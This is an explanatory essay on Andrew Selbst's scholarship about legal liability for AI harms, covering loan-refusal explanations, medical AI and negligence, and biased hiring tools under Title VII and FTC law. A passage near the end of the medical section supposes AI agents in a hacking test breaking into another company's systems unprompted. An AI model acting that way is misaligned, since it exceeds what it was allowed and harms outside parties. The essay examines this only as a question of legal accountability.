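# Andrew Selbst on liability and accountability for AI harms

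## Selbst's question, with a refused loan as the first example

Andrew D. Selbst is a professor at UCLA School of Law who writes about legal responsibility for the harm that people do with artificial intelligence. According to his CV, he studied physics and electrical engineering at MIT, designed chips for Cirrus Logic and then Analog Devices between 2005 and 2008, and earned a law degree from the University of Michigan in 2011. He clerked for two federal judges, practiced at a law firm, and was a postdoctoral scholar at the research institute Data & Society from 2017 to 2019 before joining UCLA in 2020. Data & Society's profile of him describes his subject as the legal concepts underlying accountability, such as explanation, fault and liability, and how lawyers may need to rethink them for machine learning. He is co-author, with Margot Kaminski and Paul Ohm, of the law school casebook *Artificial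 Intelligence Law*. In May 2026 they expected Foundation Press to have it ready for that fall's courses.

Programmers who use machine learning run a program that finds patterns in a large set of past examples, instead of writing the rules for a decision themselves. The result, called a model, scores new cases. Selbst asks who should answer for harm caused by decisions made this way. A refused loan is a convenient first example because US law has required lenders to explain refusals since the 1970s.

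### What the law can do about a refusal

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a low score and the lender turns her down. She suspects that the lender refuses people of her ethnic background more often than others, and she sues for discrimination. Her lawsuit seeks what lawyers call ex post liability, which is legal responsibility that a court imposes after harm. A regulator could have made the lender test the model for discriminatory results before using it. That would be ex ante regulation, meaning rules that a firm must meet before or while it uses a system, whether or not anyone has suffered harm.

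Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), the lender must also give her a statement of "specific reasons" for the refusal. This is a process duty, a duty to follow a procedure, such as testing, recording or giving reasons, rather than to reach a given result. A lender that sends an accurate statement has met the duty even if the refusal was foolish. Some process duties are also ex ante regulation because of their timing, such as a rule that requires tests before launch.

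Lawsuits differ in what the injured person has to prove. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Under products liability, makers and sellers are responsible for harm caused by a defective product. Strict liability requires no proof of fault, so even a careful defendant is liable. All three belong to tort, the law of civil wrongs such as injuries, and they matter more for Selbst's medical case than for the loan. The refused applicant would more likely rely on disparate impact, the discrimination-law claim that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification.

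A lender can answer a disparate impact claim with a legitimate business reason for the practice, but the defense fails if an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative exists. When Selbst and Solon Barocas examined credit law in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the Supreme Court had not decided whether ECOA allowed such claims, though most appeals courts that had considered the question had allowed them.

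### What the applicant learns from the notice

Regulation B, the federal rule that implements ECOA, requires the lender to state the "principal reason(s)" for a refusal. The lender may not say only that the applicant missed the qualifying score. A sample form in an appendix lists two dozen reasons, including "no credit file", "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Most creditors take their reasons from this form because using it properly protects them from challenge. In practice, they give at most four reasons.

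The applicant learns which facts about her counted against her. Sometimes that is enough, because someone whose income the lender could not verify knows what to bring next time. But the applicant does not learn how much each fact counted or where the cut-off was. She may not even learn whether a figure was too high or too low, since the official commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

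Selbst and Barocas take an example from the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, who described a real scoring system shortly after ECOA passed. Applicants got 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points between six months and a year and five months, and 27 points between a year and a half and three years and five months. They could not get back to 39 points until they had lived there for seven and a half years. If a lender refused an applicant who had lived at her address for two years, "length of residence" would be a true reason, but she could do almost nothing with it.

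Congress also meant the notices to discourage discrimination, but they are less effective at that. A lender that openly considered race would have to lie in its notices, but one that relied on a known proxy for race could truthfully cite the proxy. To bring a disparate impact claim, the applicant would need to know how often the lender refuses people in different groups, but her notice covers only her own application. She would also need to know why the lender set up its scoring as it did, because the lender's defense depends on that.

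Selbst and Barocas concede that credit models in 2018 seemed much simpler than the one in Taylor's example, probably because the notice laws had pushed lenders toward simple models. The loan example is therefore partly a warning about more complex models that lenders might adopt. The lenders' apparent response to the notice laws is also modest evidence that a process duty can change how firms build their systems.

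### Advice that depends on the lender's choices

Computer scientists have proposed a more precise kind of reason, the counterfactual explanation. It tells the applicant the smallest change in her details that would have turned the refusal into an approval, such as earning $5,000 more. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Manish Raghavan (2019) argue that this method and the older list of principal reasons both rest on assumptions that their supporters rarely defend. The first is that a change in a feature (an item of data in the model, such as income) corresponds to something a person can do. The second is that the spread of values in the lender's data is enough to put different features on a common scale. The third is that the rest of the applicant's life is irrelevant to the advice. The fourth is that the model stays the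 same over time, responds to each feature in a consistent direction, and produces only a yes or a no.

A small example with invented figures shows how much depends on these assumptions. A lender gives applicants one point for each $1,000 of income and ten points for each year in their current job, and approves anyone with 73 or more. One applicant earns $48,000 and has been in her job for two years, so she scores 48 + 20 = 68 and is refused. Either $5,000 more in income or six more months in the job would get her to 73. The reason she reads in the refusal letter depends on how the lender picks it.

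| How the lender picks the reason | Calculation | What she reads |
|---|---|---|
| Principal reason, compared with applicants who barely passed (average $43,000 and 3 years) | 5 points above them on income, 10 below on time in job | Length of employment |
| Principal reason, compared with all applicants (average $70,000 and 2.5 years) | 22 points below them on income, 5 below on time in job | Insufficient income |
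| Counterfactual, treating $5,000 as equal to one year in the job | Income must move 1 unit, time in job half a unit | Stay six more months |
| Counterfactual, treating $20,000 as equal to one year in the job | Income must move a quarter of a unit, time in job half a unit | Earn $5,000 more |

The official commentary on Regulation B suggests both comparisons as ways to identify the principal reasons for a refusal, although it is unclear whether firms use either. The two counterfactuals differ only in how many dollars they treat as equal to one year. Lenders usually derive that figure from their own data, so two lenders with identical scoring rules but different customers could give her opposite advice. Neither figure reflects how much money, effort or time she would need to make a change.

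Suppose she reads that she should earn $5,000 more. She finds a job that pays $60,000 and applies again. Her time in the job has dropped to zero, her score is 60, and she is further from the loan than when she started. If she had stayed in her old job for three months and taken a $3,000 raise, her score would have been 51 + 22.5 = 73.5 and she would have got the loan, with a smaller raise than the letter recommended. The letter's advice was based on changing her income alone, but hardly any real action changes only one factor.

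The other assumptions fail in more ordinary ways. She may want the new job for its health insurance, which the lender knows nothing about. The lender may retrain its model before her six months are up. A model could also favor people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more, so waiting would eventually hurt her. Lenders also set interest rates, so the advice might get her a loan at a rate she would never accept. Sandra Wachter and her co-authors, who had championed counterfactual explanations, proposed that the law treat each one as a promise: if the applicant makes the change, the lender must grant the credit. That would deal with retraining but do little for an applicant who lost points she already had by taking a new job.

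Choosing between the two methods is also difficult because they serve different purposes. A principal reason is closer to a justification, while a counterfactual is closer to advice. If the factor that counted most against the applicant was something she cannot change, useful advice would omit it, and she might never suspect that she had grounds for complaint. Barocas and colleagues find this especially worrying because the law requiring the notices is an anti-discrimination law.

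The lender makes all of these choices, and it can make them to its own advantage, for instance by explaining how to qualify at the interest rate that earns it the most. The obvious remedies create new problems. A lender could tailor its advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but gathering this information would invade the privacy it was supposed to respect. It could offer her many different counterfactuals, but enough of them would reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret. Barocas and colleagues allow that people sometimes gain by handing over private information, as they do when they hire a lawyer, but a lender, unlike a lawyer, has no duty to act in their interest.

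### Why explaining a model does not justify it

Selbst and Barocas argue that even if the lender published everything, the applicant might still be unable to tell whether the refusal was justified. They distinguish two problems that people tend to confuse. A model is inscrutable when its rules are too numerous and entangled for anyone to follow. It is nonintuitive when people can read the rules but cannot make sense of why they hold. Explanation helps with inscrutability, but for nonintuitiveness people fall back on asking whether a rule sounds reasonable.

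Sometimes that works very well. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia had learned to treat asthma as a sign of *lower* risk. Anyone who knows a little medicine can see that something is wrong. Patients with asthma had done better because they came to the hospital sooner and got more attention. But if the model had relied on skin cancer instead, Selbst and Barocas suggest, nobody would know whether to discard the pattern or trust it, and finding patterns that people would not have guessed is much of the reason for using machine learning.

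Intuition can also lead people to accept an explanation too easily. In another well-known case, researchers discovered that a model for telling wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow until they looked it up. They suspect the opposite explanation would have convinced them just as well.

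Other legal scholars would resolve the doubt in the refused applicant's favor. Pauline Kim argues that a model should be illegal if it has a disparate impact and nobody can sensibly explain the relationships it relies on. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich would presume that such a model is tracking membership in a protected group unless the defendant shows otherwise. Selbst and Barocas object that a strange pattern may reflect a real trait that nobody has measured, so requiring a sensible explanation would rule out sound models along with bad ones. This objection works better against Kim's ban than against Grimmelmann and Westreich's presumption, which lets the firm prove its case. To do that, the firm would need evidence of how it built the model, which is close to what Selbst and Barocas ask for.

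Selbst and Barocas propose asking why the rules are what they are, and looking for the answer in the decisions people made while building the model. In lending, someone has to decide what the model should predict. A lender trying to avoid losses might choose the likelihood of default, while one trying to maximize profit might choose expected profit per applicant, and the same person could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Someone also has to decide which data are worth paying for. Selbst and Barocas write that traditional credit scorers tended not to spend extra on data about people at the margins of society.

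Someone also decides what to do with the score. In their illustration, one creditor automatically rejects anyone whose predicted chance of default exceeds 50 percent, while a local credit union has a loan officer review everyone between 40 and 60 percent. They acknowledge that real credit decisions do not usually work this way. A stronger example is their predatory lender, which uses the same prediction of default to find good prospects in underserved communities and charge them more than their risk warrants. An applicant who studied that lender's model would find nothing wrong with it, because the harm comes from how the lender uses the prediction.

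Selbst and Barocas therefore want firms to document these choices and outsiders to have some way of seeing the documents, perhaps because the firm publishes them from the start or hands them over when someone sues. The refused applicant's lawyer could then see which alternatives the lender considered, what it gave up by rejecting them, and whether cost was the real reason. A duty to document decisions before any harm occurs would thus supply evidence for liability afterward. A court or regulator would still have to judge whether the lender's reasons meet what law and policy require, since a lender could carefully document a bad decision.

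### The question the three cases share

The loan is one of three cases that Selbst (2021) discusses in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, along with a biased hiring tool and an unsafe medical AI. He chose them to represent different harms (arbitrary decision-making, discrimination and physical injury), each of which falls under a different body of law. In all three cases, he finds that existing ways of holding someone to account are hard to use because the public knows so little about how firms develop these systems, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a firm measured the harm at all.

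This is why he turns to the algorithmic impact assessment, a required study of the harm a system might do, completed before the system is used, with a written record of the design choices and the reasons for them. But Selbst writes that such a study draws on "expertise and information to which only the creators of the project have access". So in each case one has to ask who holds the information needed to assign responsibility, and for now it is mostly the firm that may turn out to be responsible.

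## Medical AI and the limits of negligence law

When a doctor follows bad advice from an AI tool, the injured patient will probably think first of suing the doctor. But the doctor may know little more about the tool than the patient does. In *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, Selbst (2020) asks whether negligence law can still compensate the patient.

Earlier writing on AI and tort was mostly about self-driving cars, where there may be no driver to blame and liability moves to the manufacturer. Selbst pointed out that most AI in use was decision-assistance AI, which makes a recommendation to a person who then decides. A doctor owes her patients reasonable care whether or not she uses a machine. If courts treated all injuries involving these tools as the manufacturer's problem, professionals could escape their duties by buying more advanced technology. He therefore wants negligence law to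 keep holding users responsible, but he doubts that it can.

### Advice the doctor cannot check

Suppose a tool recommends a drug, the doctor prescribes it, and the drug badly harms the patient. To win a negligence claim, the patient has to identify something a careful doctor would have done differently.

Some kinds of AI make errors that are easy to recognize. A car's vision system does something people can already do, so anyone watching can tell when it has missed a crosswalk. But developers often build medical tools to find patterns that doctors cannot see, so a recommendation that surprises a doctor may be a mistake, or it may reflect one of those patterns.

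A doctor cannot use general medical statistics to tell whether the tool's recommendation is right, because the tool is supposed to identify patients who need something other than the usual treatment. The patient's outcome may not show it either, because nobody can find out how he would have done on another treatment. A wrong diagnosis usually comes to light eventually, but often through the injury it causes, which is too late to help the doctor decide. Selbst concludes that she must believe the tool or not "almost as an article of faith".

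That leaves the earlier decision to use the tool. If it was so unreliable that no careful hospital would have adopted it, the patient has a case. But if it makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, and using it was reasonable, a court cannot call the doctor careless for missing an error that no doctor could have detected. In Selbst's view, the court can then only hold her liable without fault, which is strict liability, or find her not liable. He thinks courts are unlikely to choose strict liability for every AI error. She would still be liable for following obviously wrong advice, such as advice to give thalidomide to a pregnant woman, an example he takes from the health law scholar Nicholson Price.

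Negligence law may apply more widely than Selbst's argument suggests. Hospitals also decide how to test a tool on their own patients, how to train staff and when to stop using it, and a patient could argue that any of those decisions was careless. Selbst's argument is most convincing for an individual doctor deciding whether to follow a tool's recommendation.

A doctor's legal position changes if she can see what the tool relies on. Caruana and colleagues studied a pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Selbst reasons that a doctor who could see this and failed to overrule the model could be liable for malpractice. This reasoning applies only to errors that conflict with what doctors already know, which the imagined link with skin cancer does not. He expects puzzling patterns like that link to be more common, since a hospital has less reason to buy a tool that finds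 only what its doctors would have guessed.

Experience could also help. Mark Sendak and colleagues studied a sepsis detection tool in Duke University's hospital system and found that staff gradually developed new expertise in working with it. If doctors learn which cases a tool tends to get wrong, courts can expect them to act on that knowledge.

### Half the errors, but different patients

Selbst imagines a hospital that misdiagnoses 10 percent of its cancer screenings and adopts a tool that reduces the figure to 5 percent. For every 1,000 patients, 50 are misdiagnosed instead of 100. Selbst thinks machines and people make different mistakes, so the 50 are probably almost all people whom doctors would have diagnosed correctly, rather than half of the original 100.

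He does not estimate how far the two sets of errors overlap, but the arithmetic is simple for a few possibilities.

| Relationship between the tool's errors and the doctors' | Spared by the tool | Newly harmed | Harmed either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool errs only where doctors would have erred | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| The two sets of errors are unrelated | 95 | 45 | 5 |
| The tool never errs where doctors would have erred | 100 | 50 | 0 |

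In every row, the hospital harms 50 fewer people with the tool, and few patients would want it to give the tool up. But in the second and third rows, nearly everyone it still harms would have been fine with an unaided doctor. By the reasoning above, they have no negligence claim against the doctor who used the tool. Some of the 100 harmed without the tool would have had a claim, because their doctors had been careless.

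A missed cancer is not always malpractice, so others among the 100 would have received no compensation either. Selbst accepts that negligence law has always left some injuries uncompensated, which people call accidents, but he worries that with AI this would become the normal result. He supports the claim about different patients with reasoning, not data, but a hospital could check it by giving the same old scans to its doctors and to the tool.

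### Attention, security and unequal benefits

Selbst describes three other complications, one of which is that people are bad at supervising machines. In some partly automated cars, the driver has nothing to do for long periods and must then take over within moments. Doctors have a similar problem with software that warns them about dangerous drug combinations. Michael Greenberg and Susan Ridgely found that such systems often gave so many warnings that doctors stopped paying attention, while the software recorded every warning they ignored.

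In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver behind the wheel. Prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Selbst, writing before the case ended, connected the charge to what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a system they had little control over.

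Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so the case is not a clean example of human limits. The investigators also criticized Uber's safety procedures. Because the driver pleaded guilty, no jury decided how much attention the law can demand of someone in her position. Selbst thought courts in other cases might instead excuse drivers for failing at something the average person cannot do.

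Security is another complication. Researchers have altered medical images in ways a person would not notice, causing a tool to change its reading of a mole from malignant to benign or the reverse. It is unclear whether a doctor should have to check for such tampering.

Finally, a tool may help some patients more than others. Suppose it improves the diagnosis of a condition greatly in men but only slightly in women. Roughly as many women suffer a missed diagnosis as before, but those who could once have won a malpractice case now probably cannot. Negligence law imposes no duty to distribute safety fairly, and Selbst sees a similar gap in discrimination law, which also depends on finding a decision-maker at fault.

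### Why courts may not catch up unaided

Negligence law has adapted to many new machines as people learned how the machines fail, industries settled on good practice, and juries came to recognize carelessness. Selbst gives three reasons why it may not adapt to AI in the same way unless legislatures help.

The first is opacity. Developers keep their data and test results secret, so the public does not learn which failures are common or avoidable. An expert witness who works for one company will know little about how another built its model. Lawsuits may not reveal this information, since judges in some criminal cases have let companies withhold similar information even from defendants.

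AI also depends heavily on context. Developers often train the same tool on different local data, so unlike identical drills from a factory, it may make different mistakes in different hospitals. Courts may therefore not see enough similar cases to build up a standard.

The third reason is that the technology may change before courts work out what reasonable care with the old version required, even though secrets eventually leak and failures become public.

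Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, suggests that commercial developers may be able to agree on common standards of good practice because they use fairly similar methods and belong to a fairly small community, although he admits that early attempts at standards have been vague. Meanwhile, he suggests, courts could judge developers by the customs of their field, as they often judge doctors. This could help a patient who sues the developer, but it would do less for a doctor who needs to know for which of her own patients the tool is likely to be wrong.

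Selbst wants the law to require interpretable systems, transparency and documentation, and he suggests a public collection of AI failures that courts and users could learn from. He also supports Price's proposal to match the standard of care to the risk. A doctor could follow a recommendation for extra monitoring without special evidence that the tool works, but a recommendation for a powerful drug would require some validation first. This would leave fewer cases in which nobody knows what care was required.

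### The trouble with suing the manufacturer

Products liability may not be a better route than negligence, even though the manufacturer knows more than the doctor. No diagnostic tool is perfectly accurate, so an error does not prove that the tool was defective. Even if the error rate was too high, a sound tool might have made the same mistake, so Selbst asks whether the defect caused this patient's injury.

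Suppose a sound tool would misdiagnose 50 patients in 1,000, and a defective one misdiagnoses 80, including the same 50. The defect caused 30 of the 80 injuries. If nobody can tell which 30, each patient can show only a 37.5 percent chance that the defect was to blame. Civil plaintiffs normally have to show more than 50 percent, so all 80 could lose. If the sound tool exists, someone could run the patients' scans through it and identify the 30, but often it will be a hypothetical design that an expert describes in court.

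Selbst therefore thinks society may need a way to compensate people that does not depend on finding fault. He lists strict liability, broad insurance and ex ante regulation as options. As examples of ex ante regulation, he mentions algorithmic impact assessments and Andrew Tutt's proposal for an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration.

Strict liability or insurance could compensate the 50 patients in the screening example without anyone having to explain the tool's mistakes. Regulation might prevent some of the injuries but would not by itself compensate the remaining victims. Selbst says that these options can be combined, and that regulation could help negligence law work again. A specialist agency would learn how AI systems tend to fail, and assessments would supply information that courts now lack.

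Choi argues that strict liability encourages developers to use what they know about preventing harm, but if they do not know how to prevent it at reasonable cost, it only penalizes them for releasing the product. He grants that people may want this if they think AI is not ready for release.

### Asking how the tool came to be that way

The 2020 article mostly takes the doctor's ignorance as given. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024), in *Deconstructing Design Decisions*, examine where it comes from. Engineers manage complicated systems through abstraction. They define a component by its inputs, its outputs and how they relate, so that nobody using it needs to know what happens inside. This is useful engineering, but it also implies that the developer is responsible for the component's inner workings and the user only for what she puts into it.

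In their main medical example, a developer trains a tumor-detection tool on evenly lit images. A doctor uses an image taken with a bright light in the room, the tool misses the cancer, and the patient dies. If the developer had specified that the tool accepts only evenly lit images, the lighting would appear to be the doctor's responsibility. If the developer had specified only "images", or nothing at all, the doctor would have had no reason to worry about lighting. This choice can determine who seems careless years later, even though the developer may have made it to save money or improve sales, or may not have thought about it.

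Selbst and colleagues want courts to examine such choices even when the patient sues only the doctor. An expert on computer vision could tell the court what developers normally do. The court could ask whether the hospital should have tested the tool itself or checked for peer-reviewed research on it, and whether taking better pictures would have been cheaper than building software to handle every kind of lighting. The doctor might still win, but the court would have made its own judgment instead of adopting the developer's assumptions.

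Judges already do similar work in products liability and software copyright cases, so Selbst and colleagues think they are capable of it. They are less confident that judges will think to do it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a proprietary risk score in sentencing and showed little interest in how its makers had designed it.

These questions give a court a better basis for deciding a case than a choice between strict liability and no liability. A doctor who ignored a clear warning about lighting was careless in the ordinary sense. But the approach depends on records of what the developer considered, and Selbst and colleagues acknowledge that such records may be hard to find. They want developers to document their design choices and reasons, and expect developers to do more of this once courts start asking.

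### Negligence claims against developers

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is more favorable to negligence law, but he is writing about the companies that develop and release foundation models, the general-purpose AI behind chatbots and software agents. Selbst is writing about doctors who use tools made by others. Both could be right, because a doctor may have no way to foresee an error that the developer could have found by testing.

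Ramakrishnan argues that negligence suits these models because it is flexible. The same model can write software, advise a customer or carry out a plan online, and a general duty of reasonable care can cover all of these. Negligence also accounts better for the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people than the alternatives do.

His defense is qualified, because he wants courts to change the law in two ways. The first is to allow claims for some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. The second is to adopt a malfunction doctrine like the one in products liability. Under that doctrine, if a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

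Selbst had already expressed doubts about a malfunction doctrine for software in products liability. He noted that no one can test for every bug, so it is unclear how the doctrine could apply without becoming strict liability for bugs. Ramakrishnan's version avoids some of this problem by focusing on flagrant behavior. That focus also means it would probably not help most of the 50 patients in the screening example, because a tool known to be wrong 5 percent of the time has not clearly malfunctioned when it misreads one scan.

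Ramakrishnan also thinks liability is not enough and that ex ante regulation is urgently needed, because companies that fear lawsuits may avoid investigating the risks of their own models or telling anyone about them. This conflicts with Selbst and colleagues' hope that closer questioning in court will lead developers to keep better records. A developer could respond to the same lawsuit by documenting its decisions carefully or by making sure there was nothing damaging to find. A legal requirement to test and keep records would make the second response harder.

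### AI that acts without a human decision

The argument about the doctor assumes a tool with a single purpose and a person who decides whether to follow its recommendation. In 2020 Selbst wrote that every AI product on the market had a limited purpose and that artificial general intelligence was "at best many years off". The general-purpose agents that Ramakrishnan describes are not limited in that way.

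Selbst had considered how such a change might affect foreseeability. Courts traditionally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, the particular risk or the particular victim. A medical tool raises no special difficulty on any of these, since misdiagnosis is the expected harm and the patient is the obvious victim. He compared this to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which astonished experts in 2016 with a move that was still within the game. Calling in a bomb threat to avoid losing would have been unpredictable in a different sense. More autonomous and versatile systems, he wrote, might make the kind of harm harder to foresee, but they might also make more harms count as foreseeable, because everyone would know that the system could do almost anything.

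Suppose a developer tests how well its AI agents can break into computers, and during the test the agents break into another company's systems, although nobody told them to. The victim sues the developer for negligence. The analysis below applies Selbst's categories to this case, but it is not his own.

The kind of harm seems easy to foresee, because a company that tests whether its agents can break into computers has reason to worry that they will break into the wrong ones. The developer might not have predicted how the agents would do it or whom they would attack, but Choi writes that the precise manner of an injury does not matter if its general nature was foreseeable. This would help the victim prove foreseeability, but not that the safeguards were inadequate. To decide whether they were, a court would need to know what the developer knew about its agents and which precautions it had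 considered, and much of that information would probably be in the developer's records.

The reasoning that protects the doctor helps this developer much less. The doctor received a recommendation she could not evaluate from someone else's tool. The developer built the agents and set up the test, and no outside user stood between the agents' actions and the harm. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine could also matter a great deal here. Breaking into a company's computers is a crime when a person does it, so under his proposal the victim could reach a jury without first finding the mistake in the developer's safeguards.

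## The biased hiring tool and the Federal Trade Commission

US law does not generally require employers to tell applicants why they were rejected. An applicant who suspects that a hiring tool works against women will probably rely on a disparate impact claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work. The Supreme Court recognized such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about tests and diploma requirements, and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991.

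The claim has three steps, much like a claim against a lender. The plaintiff shows that the practice has an unequal effect on her group, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the plaintiff can respond by showing a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

### A model that learns from biased ratings

An employer that wants a model to find good applicants has to decide what "good" means and supply examples of past employees who met that standard. Barocas and Selbst (2015) told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that these choices can build discrimination into a model even when nobody intends it (*Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*).

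Suppose half the men and half the women in a company's sales force did the job well. Supervisors gave high ratings to all the good men but to only three in five of the good women. The company trains a model to predict high ratings. The data doesn't list anyone's sex, but the model uses details that correlate with it, such as a degree from a women's college. Then 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group would do the job well. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model predicts ratings perfectly.

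| Applicants | Would do the job well | Would get a high rating | Recommended by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 women | 50 | 30 | 30 |

The model recommends women at 60 percent of the rate for men. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a figure below 80 percent is generally evidence of an adverse effect. An applicant who had these numbers could probably get past the first step.

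The figures are invented, but something similar happened at St. George's Hospital, which trained a program to reproduce its staff's judgments of medical school applicants. Those judgments had been racist and sexist, and the program matched them 90 to 95 percent of the time. James Grimmelmann described the case in 2014 in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.

Biased ratings are only one reason a hiring tool can be unfair. If few older people have worked at a company, its model may miss the qualities that made those few successful. If its records list colleges but not skills, the model may favor famous colleges, from which members of some groups graduate at lower rates. Even fair ratings can mislead if a hostile workplace kept capable people from doing their best work.

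### Why accuracy is a defense

At the second step, the court first considers whether the trait the model predicts matters for the job. An employer could not easily defend rejecting someone over signs of a criminal record if a record had no bearing on the work. Sales performance matters for a sales job, so the court then considers whether the model predicts it well enough.

The guidelines allow an employer to prove this by showing a statistically significant correlation between the model's scores and important elements of job performance. Courts differ on how strict to be, but a predictive test generally does not have to be perfect. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014; final version 2016), Barocas and Selbst recognized that this standard suits data mining unusually well, because data mining is a search for statistical correlations. They wrote that Title VII "would appear to bless" the use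 of the model unless an applicant had a practical way to show that the correlations were spurious.

In the example, the company compares the model's predictions with its supervisors' ratings and finds no errors. The ratings leave out the same 20 capable women as the model, and the company has no unbiased record to check either against.

Better ratings would not solve every problem, because an accurate model can also discriminate. Evolv, a company that sold software for predicting which workers would quit, found that commuting distance was one of the best predictors. It dropped distance from its model because, in segregated cities, where people live can be closely related to their race. Other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how useful a factor must be to justify its use when it is also closely related to race.

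They predicted that accurate models would pass in court, but noted that this prediction might be wrong because some courts rely on common sense instead of statistical validation. That could help applicants, since many of the correlations that data mining finds make little sense to people.

### The alternative that the employer refuses

The obvious alternative to the biased model is a corrected one that recommends all 50 capable women as well as the 50 capable men. Measured against the supervisors' ratings, it would be wrong about 20 of the 200 applicants. The better model would therefore seem only 90 percent accurate, and the company could argue that it served its purpose less well than the old one.

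Barocas and Selbst described two other difficulties. A court may see that the results are unequal but be unable to find the cause, and then nobody can specify the alternative that the employer is supposed to have refused. The employer may also have bought the tool from a vendor and be unable to change it, in which case it can hardly have refused to fix it.

A stricter rule would let employers use only tests that measure the minimum requirements for a job. Barocas and Selbst thought this would exclude faulty models but also stop nearly all data mining in hiring, which they did not want. They believed careful use of data could reduce discrimination, and that many employers would fix their models voluntarily once they learned they were overlooking good candidates. They pointed out that instead of treating a prediction of failure as settled, an employer can change who succeeds at work, for instance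 by offering more training.

### Harm without an obvious wrongdoer

Disparate impact law fits this kind of harm better than negligence law, which Selbst criticized for ignoring differences between groups. A disparate impact claim at least begins with a comparison between groups, and the applicant does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

By the third step, however, the court is examining what one employer refused to do. The supervisors gave biased ratings but did not choose the model. The vendor may not have known that the ratings were biased, and the manager who bought the tool may have hoped to make hiring fairer. Twenty capable women lose their chance at a job, and it is hard to say who should answer for it. Grimmelmann raised the same worry in Jotwell. If a data broker excluded certain neighborhoods from a tenant database and an employer later used that database to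 screen applicants, race would have influenced the hiring, but almost nobody could reconstruct how.

Selbst sees this gap in negligence law too. He has also written an article on discrimination, "Artificial Intelligence and the Discrimination Injury", which UCLA School of Law's *Recent Faculty Scholarship* lists as forthcoming in the *Florida Law Review* in 2026.

### Discrimination as an unfair business practice

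In *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, Selbst and Barocas (2023) propose a way around some of these problems. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. The practice does not have to be illegal under any other law.

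The hiring tool seems to meet the first two conditions. Losing a chance at a job is a substantial injury. Selbst and Barocas would also count damage to a whole group's social standing, according to *How the FTC Could Regulate Algorithmic Discrimination*, The Regulatory Review's summary of their article. Applicants cannot avoid a tool if they do not know that an employer is using it.

The last condition is harder to meet. The vendor would argue that its tool finds good salespeople quickly and cheaply. But in its few actions against discrimination, the FTC has considered whether the harm was strictly necessary to achieve the benefits. It could therefore ask whether the vendor needed to train on those ratings, rather than whether the tool as a whole was worth having. If the vendor could have checked the ratings for bias first, it could have kept most of the benefit without the harm. This reasoning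 would be weaker against a factor like distance from work, because removing it makes the predictions worse.

A vendor might also object that job applicants are not consumers of its product. Selbst and Barocas do include employers among the businesses the FTC could pursue, and they stress that Congress told the agency to regulate commerce broadly.

Weighing the tool's benefits assumes that it has some. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, I. Elizabeth Kumar, Aaron Horwitz and Selbst argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that many AI systems in use do not work, and that policymakers often consider whether the systems are ethical without first asking whether they work. The paper argues that ordinary remedies such as consumer protection law become easier to use once people ask whether a product functions.

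### What the FTC could reach

Most discrimination statutes cover particular decisions in particular sectors, such as hiring, lending and housing. Selbst and Barocas want the FTC to act against discrimination that those statutes don't cover.

| | Typical limit of discrimination law | What the FTC could add |
|---|---|---|
| Sectors | Employment, credit, housing and a few others | Other commercial products, such as phones |
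| Actors | Those who make the decision, such as employers and lenders | Vendors that sell them the software |
| Harms | Those that the statutes list | A product that works worse for some groups, such as face recognition on a phone |
| Practices | Discriminatory decisions | Practices that promote discrimination without being discriminatory themselves |

Vendors matter most in the hiring case. Title VII covers employers, employment agencies and labor organizations, but it does not explicitly cover a company that only sells them a test. An order against the vendor could fix the tool for all its customers at once.

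This gap may be smaller than it seemed in 2023. *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, by Yunsieg Kim and Jacob Eisler (2026), discusses *Mobley v. Workday*. The plaintiff had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and received only rejections, one in less than an hour. In 2024 a federal court in California let his disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 it allowed the case to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated.

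The FTC also has practical advantages over someone like Mobley. It can investigate before it sues, so it does not need to start with the evidence. It does not have to assemble a class of victims, and it has to prove only that injury is likely. The EEOC, by comparison, cannot issue rules for private employers or bring cases against them before its own tribunal.

### The example of data security

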